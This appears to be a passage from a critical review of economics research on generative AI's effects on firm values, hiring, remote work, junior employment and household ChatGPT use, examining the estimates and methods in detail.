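When only core tasks are exposed (s = 0), the effect is 0.380, so a one-standard-deviation increase in exposure (0.078) raises a firm's value by about 3%. When only supplemental tasks are exposed (s = 1), the effect is −1.557, and the same increase lowers the firm's value by about 12%. Dessaint finds the same reversal in earnings forecasts and profits. The negative effect is odd, because the authors argue that both kinds of exposure can make a firm more valuable. For example, an architecture firm should not lose 12% of its value because its architects spend less time on manuals.

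Hardly any firm can have purely supplemental exposure, so the 12% is an extrapolation far beyond the data. But the effect turns negative once s passes about 0.20, which is not an extreme value. If workers or customers captured the benefit, owners would gain nothing but would not lose much either. The supplemental share may reflect some other feature of the firms that did badly in those two weeks. In that case, the contrast between core and supplemental tasks is weaker evidence about share prices than about hiring, where the signs are as the authors predicted. In the current abstract, Eisfeldt, Schubert and Zhang still conclude in favor of substitution and do not address either objection.

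### Schubert on AI and jobs

Schubert described the job results more cautiously at the Atlanta Fed conference in May 2026. He said that exposed firms had reduced hiring for their most exposed roles, but might be hiring for roles that did not exist before. He also said that hiring had not fallen much for workers with only supplemental tasks exposed, whereas the 2024 draft reports an increase. He repeated that exposure does not mean harm.

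He also acknowledged that most studies have so far found small effects on employment. This may be because firms are still working out where AI fits into their organization, or because gains in some jobs offset losses in others. The second explanation is consistent with his own results, but offsetting gains and losses would be hard to distinguish from AI having had little effect so far.

An audience member raised the Jevons paradox: when something becomes cheaper to produce, people may buy so much more of it that total demand for the inputs rises. If AI makes programmers more efficient, employers might hire more of them. Schubert replied that he takes no strong position on this in his research and that the effect will differ by occupation. He gave the example of an MBA student who had used AI to build a dashboard for his children's sports games that predicted whether they would win. Such tools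 could create work for design experts, because many more people will want good versions. He also expects new jobs in preparing data for AI systems, checking their output and defending against cyberattacks.

The exposure scores date from 2023, and Schubert said that any such estimate is "almost immediately out of date". Agents are a particular problem for the method because a rubric that rates each task separately cannot capture that one system now does several tasks in sequence. Schubert dates the rise of agents to November 2025, when models became able to carry out about ten steps in a row without the whole sequence failing. Chava showed the same audience a benchmark on which the newest models succeeded half the time at tasks that take a person 16 hours.

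The scores' age doesn't weaken the event study, since investors in December 2022 were reacting to the ChatGPT of that month. It is more of a problem for predicting which jobs will change next. The scores may still rank occupations reasonably well, but they understate how much of each job current models can do. Schubert offers the scores for occupations and listed firms as a free download in *Generative AI Projects*, and was still using them in August 2026.

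## Which firms and households adopt generative AI, and what they gain

Many firms and households that could use generative AI do not. Schubert traces part of the difference in adoption among firms to remote work during the pandemic. He and two co-authors also use browsing records to find out which households took up ChatGPT and how their time online changed.

### Remote work as a step toward AI

In the August 2026 version of *Organizational Technology Ladders*, Schubert argues that adopting one technology can make the next one cheaper to adopt. Companies that had staff work from home during the pandemic often had to invest in cloud services, security and data systems, and hire people who could run them. Much of this technology and expertise was still useful when ChatGPT arrived.

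He tests the idea using job postings from 87,032 American firms. The average firm offered remote or hybrid work in 1.3% of its postings in 2019 and in 6.0% in 2021–2022. In the year to September 2024, only 3.6% of firms mentioned generative AI in any posting, and the average firm mentioned it in 0.09% of its postings.

Firms with more remote work do mention AI more often. But the jobs that people can do from home also tend to be those in which a chatbot is useful, and some managers like to try anything new. Schubert therefore uses competition for workers as an instrument. Employees value working from home, so a firm comes under pressure to offer it when other local employers are likely to. For each firm he calculates, from 2019 postings,

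pressure = remote potential of its local labor markets × remote potential of its own jobs,

where remote potential is the share of jobs that people could do from home. An invented insurer with a share of 80% scores 0.8 × 0.6 = 0.48 in a city where the share is 60%, and 0.32 in a city where it is 40%. A restaurant chain with a share of 10% scores 0.06 and 0.04. Schubert also controls for each of the two factors separately. The estimate therefore depends on whether the gap between office firms and restaurants is wider in cities full of office work.

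Schubert finds that, across firms, 10 percentage points more remote hiring in 2021–2022 raised the share of postings that mention generative AI by 0.4 points. Across occupations within the same firm, the effect was 0.7 points. A firm's general interest in new technology cannot explain the second figure, because it comes from comparing jobs at the same employer. Both effects are several times the average share of postings that mention generative AI, although a 10-point difference in remote hiring is more than the average firm's entire remote share.

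The size of the effects is less certain than their direction. Without the instrument, the same comparisons give 0.035 and 0.005 points. Schubert infers that firms that choose remote work for their own reasons are less inclined to adopt AI. But cities with more office work also have more AI specialists, and office firms may benefit most from them, which would inflate the instrumented estimates. Some of his tests give evidence against this. The instrument does not predict which firms increased their hiring for AI skills between 2017 and 2019, and a second instrument, based on commuting times, also gives positive effects. However, the estimates depend partly on technology firms and cities. Without the technology sector, the effect across firms halves to 0.2 points, though the effect within firms stays at 0.7. A comparison of the same firm's hiring in different cities gives 0.8 points, which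 falls to 0.5 without San Francisco, San Jose and Seattle.

### Useful skills or disappointment with remote work?

Remote work could lead to AI for two reasons, which Schubert combines in a model. It makes a firm keener to adopt AI if

saving on setup costs + g × ρ × D > g × r.

Here g is the amount of work AI would take over, ρ is the damage remote work does to coordination, D is how much the work depends on good decisions, and r is the productivity workers gain at home, for instance by not commuting. A firm loses little by automating work that its remote staff do badly, but more if they do it well.

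The evidence for the first reason, lower setup costs, is fairly good. By 2022, firms under pressure to go remote were hiring more for computer occupations, data management and machine learning, and were looking for more managers. Firms that had such skills before the pandemic were more likely to turn exposure to AI into adoption. Schubert also used a language model to analyze companies' earnings calls. In 47% of the calls with evidence of AI adoption, companies said earlier work in machine learning or analytics had helped, and in 44% they said the same of existing data systems.

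To test the second reason, he looks at firms that ordered staff back to the office, which he takes as a sign that remote work had gone badly. At these firms, 10 points more remote hiring raised AI mentions by about 1.0 point, compared with 0.4 elsewhere. Schubert calls this result suggestive, and there are good reasons not to claim more. He recorded the policies in March 2025, after the period in which he measured adoption, and he counts even one required office day a week as a mandate. He could also identify mandates only at companies he matched to a database of listed firms. The firms with mandates, under 1% of the sample, may simply be larger and better known than the rest.

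In the April 2025 draft, Schubert found that firms with weaker managerial skills were more likely to adopt AI after going remote, which supported the second reason. That result reversed in the 2026 version, where the response is larger at firms with more managerial capacity.

At the industry level, AI mentions in job postings agree fairly well with what executives tell investors about AI. But postings miss much of existing employees' AI use, and they don't show whether AI makes anyone more productive.

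### A finding that did not survive

The 2025 draft reported larger effects of remote work on AI adoption, 0.6 points across firms and 2.2 within them. The estimates differ partly because the draft mostly counted fully remote jobs, while the new version also includes hybrid ones. With fully remote jobs alone, the new estimate within firms is 1.0.

But the draft also found that, after ChatGPT's release, the 10% of firms most exposed to generative AI cut their remote hiring by about 19% relative to a weighted mix of other firms with similar earlier trends. Schubert concluded that AI was replacing remote workers. The August 2026 version omits both the estimate and the conclusion.

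The 19% figure still appears in UCLA Anderson Review's *Your Remote Job May Help AI Replace You*, which warns that remote workers may have helped their employers automate their jobs. Schubert has not shown that the figure was wrong, but his current evidence suggests only that remote work speeds up the adoption of AI. Whether AI then eliminates remote jobs is an open question.

### Did AI or remote work reduce junior hiring?

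Since 2022, the share of new hires who are at the start of their careers has fallen sharply in several rich countries. In *The Broken Ladder*, Lambert and Schindler (2026) argue that remote work explains this fall better than generative AI does. Many economists blame AI because the fall is concentrated in occupations exposed to it. The two explanations are easy to confuse because the occupations most exposed to AI are largely those that people can do from home. The rank correlation between AI exposure and the ability to work from home is 0.77.

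Lambert and Schindler analyze 243 million new hires and 407 million job postings from the United States, Britain, Canada and Australia between 2017 and 2025. Their measures of remote work and AI each predict the fall in the junior share of new hires when used alone. An occupation two standard deviations higher on either measure had a junior share about 5 percentage points lower by 2025. When they include both measures, the effect of remote work remains, while the effect of AI shrinks sharply and is often statistically indistinguishable from zero. They suggest that beginners are harder to supervise and learn more slowly when colleagues are at home. Firms that advertised remote jobs in 2021–2022 also later hired relatively fewer juniors than firms with a similar mix of occupations.

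This casts doubt on the research Schubert cites in the remote work study for the view that AI favors senior workers, and on the reading of weaker hiring in exposed occupations as a sign that AI is replacing workers. In the study of firm values, postings fell 8% in more exposed occupations relative to less exposed ones, and remote work could account for part of that gap. Schubert's claim that remote work speeds up AI adoption is not affected, nor is the finding that share prices rose at exposed firms.

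Lambert and Schindler challenge the 8% figure only indirectly, because they measure the junior share of hiring, not total hiring. It is also not obvious why remote work would reduce postings where AI can do core tasks but raise them where it can do only supplemental ones. Lambert and Schindler themselves do not rule out large effects of AI on the labor market.

One of Schubert's own results supports them. By 2022, almost all of which preceded ChatGPT's release, firms under pressure to offer remote work were already asking more often for at least five years of experience. But if remote work also leads firms to adopt AI, some of the later fall in junior hiring at remote firms may still be due to AI. Comparing firms by their past remote hiring cannot separate the effect of AI from the direct effect of remote work. The effects of remote work on AI postings look too small for AI to explain much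 of the fall, unless postings greatly understate how much firms use AI.

### Who uses ChatGPT at home

Much use of generative AI happens outside work, so job postings don't capture it. *The Household Impact of Generative AI* (Blank, Schubert and Zhang, 2026) uses browsing records from more than 200,000 American households between 2021 and 2024. The records come from Comscore, a company that gives households software and other benefits in exchange for permission to record their browsing. They include every website visited on a home computer, but not activity on phones.

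By the end of 2024, 16.3% of households had used ChatGPT on these computers. The share varied widely by income and by the age of the head of the household:

| Households that had ever used ChatGPT | Late 2023 | Late 2024 |
|---|---|---|
| All | 9.3% | 16.3% |
| Low income | 7.1% | 13.3% |
| High income | 12.0% | 20.3% |
| Young | 14.1% | 24.1% |
| Old | 6.3% | 10.6% |

Blank and colleagues describe a "generative AI divide" that is widening in percentage points: the income gap grew from 4.9 to 7.0 points and the age gap from 7.8 to 13.5. In relative terms, high-income households went from 1.7 times the low-income rate to 1.5 times, and the ratio between young and old hardly changed. Gaps in points usually widen while a technology is spreading fast, so one year of growth is weak evidence about whether the divide will last. The data also exclude phone use, which adds uncertainty because some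 groups may rely on phones more than others. A Pew survey in February 2024 found that 23% of adults had used ChatGPT, about twice the share of households in the browsing data that spring.

### More leisure, but no less work

Someone who loses a job may start using ChatGPT for cover letters and also spend more time on job sites, but the chatbot did not cause the second change. The authors therefore use a household's exposure in 2021 as an instrument for its ChatGPT use. Exposure is the share of the household's 2021 browsing time spent on sites that score four or five out of five for how many of their main activities ChatGPT could help with, and it averages 10.7%. To score the sites, a language model listed five main activities for each of about 160,000 websites and judged which of them ChatGPT could help with. Wikipedia scores five, Google three and Facebook zero.

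The model also classified the sites as productive (such as search, shopping and education), leisure (such as social media and streaming) or mixed. Blank and colleagues find that using ChatGPT raised leisure browsing to about 4.5 times its previous level and left productive browsing unchanged, even when time on ChatGPT is included.

That large number comes from dividing one small effect by another. One standard deviation more exposure goes with a 2.5-point higher chance of having used ChatGPT and about 4% more leisure browsing. The method attributes the whole 4% to the extra 2.5% of households that took up ChatGPT, which implies a huge increase in leisure browsing for those households. The margin of error runs from about 10% more leisure browsing to 18 times as much. If exposed households had any other reason to spend more time on leisure sites, the division would magnify that effect too.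 For example, education sites are prominent among the highly exposed sites, and schoolchildren in 2021 were three years older by 2024, so they may have browsed more for leisure anyway. The estimates do control for the types of site a household visited, and they show no difference in trends in the year before ChatGPT's release.

They also looked at what households did online in the same half hour as a ChatGPT visit. Productive sites took up 80% of that browsing and leisure sites 8%, which suggests that people mostly used the chatbot for chores, study and research. The split partly reflects how the sites were labeled. Google is labeled productive even when someone uses it to look up a football score, and it is by far the most overrepresented site in these half hours.

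### From browsing time to efficiency

The browsing records show how long a task took but not what the household got done. To estimate efficiency, Blank and colleagues use a model in which households divide their time between productive and leisure activities. Productive tasks are a "necessity". A household that can file its taxes twice as fast does not file twice as many returns, so it spends less time on them. Leisure is a "luxury", so households spend more time on it when they have time to spare.

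1. The authors first measure how people divide extra time online, using rainfall as an instrument because it keeps people indoors. When total browsing rises by 10%, productive browsing rises by 9.3% and leisure browsing by 13.7%. Productive time therefore normally grows 9.3 ÷ 13.7 = 0.68 times as fast as leisure time.
2. ChatGPT raised the logarithm of leisure time by 1.512. Productive time should then have risen by 0.68 × 1.512 = 1.02.
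3. It rose by only 0.01. The model attributes the gap of 1.01 to greater efficiency, because households needed less time for the same tasks.
4. Converted from logarithms, a gap of 1.01 is a gain of 176%.

This is the top of the range and assumes that ChatGPT does nothing for leisure. If it also makes leisure more rewarding, people will spend more time on it for that reason, and productive tasks need a smaller gain to explain the gap. How much smaller depends on the average elasticity, which describes how strongly the time spent on an activity responds when the activity becomes more efficient. The browsing data cannot reveal it, so the authors try several values:

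| Average elasticity | No gain for leisure | Half the productive gain | The same gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.73 | 176% | 174% | 174% |
| 0.90 | 176% | 76% | 66% |
| 1.00 | 176% | 29% | 24% |
| 1.07 | 176% | 1.5% | 1.2% |

The preferred range of 76–176% comes from the second row, excluding the last column. The paper calls 0.90 a "pragmatic choice" because it is the midpoint of the values that keep productive tasks a necessity and leisure a luxury. The model is based on an earlier study whose value, 0.73, would put every estimate near 175%.

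There is a more serious problem with these percentages. They are "scaled" gains and not increases in speed. In the model,

1 + scaled gain = (speed after ÷ speed before)^(1 − η),

where η is the elasticity for productive tasks, 0.931 times the average. With an average of 0.90, the exponent is only 0.16. A scaled gain of 76% then means that households complete productive tasks about 32 times as fast, and a gain of 176% means about 520 times. Every entry in the table implies a speed-up of at least 23 times, even the 1.2%.

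Blank and colleagues nevertheless describe the result as roughly a doubling of efficiency, and compare it with workplace experiments in which AI made people about 25–56% more productive. Those experiments measured actual speed or output, so the comparison does not hold. As an example of a very large saving, they describe a leaking faucet, where two minutes with ChatGPT might replace 20 to 30 minutes of forums and videos. That is 10 to 15 times as fast, far less than the average speedup the model requires. Most likely the leisure estimate is much too high, or something besides saved time contributed to it.

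The records do not directly show any saved time either. Productive browsing did not fall, and total browsing rose to about 3.5 times its earlier level, so the extra leisure time must have come from outside the recorded browsing. It may have come from offline chores, but also from television or a phone. Someone who moved an hour of social media from phone to laptop would appear to have gained an hour of leisure. The study gives reasonable evidence that people use ChatGPT at home mainly for useful tasks, but its efficiency figures are not reliable.

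### Help for lagging households, and a dispute over regulation

Blank and colleagues recommend training, technology literacy programs or subsidies for groups that use generative AI less, particularly older and lower-income households. They worry that early users will also gain an advantage at work if what they learn at home carries over, but they do not test this. Their estimates are for households that took up ChatGPT because it suited what they already did online, so people who start because of a subsidy may benefit less.

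They also want regulators to count the benefits to households, which official statistics mostly miss. Schubert has criticized a New York State Senate bill, S7263, that would make companies liable for damages when their chatbots give substantive advice that legally requires a professional license, for instance in medicine or law. Companies could not avoid liability just by telling users that they are talking to a machine. The case for the bill is that a person who practices medicine without a license commits a crime, and a company should not escape responsibility because software gave the advice.

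The household study bears on both sides of this dispute. It lists reading up on a symptom before deciding whether to see a doctor among the tasks with the largest expected savings, and companies might block such questions if they faced lawsuits over the answers. But browsing records cannot show whether an answer was right. A household that quickly received bad medical advice would count as more efficient, even though the bill is meant to deter that kind of harm.
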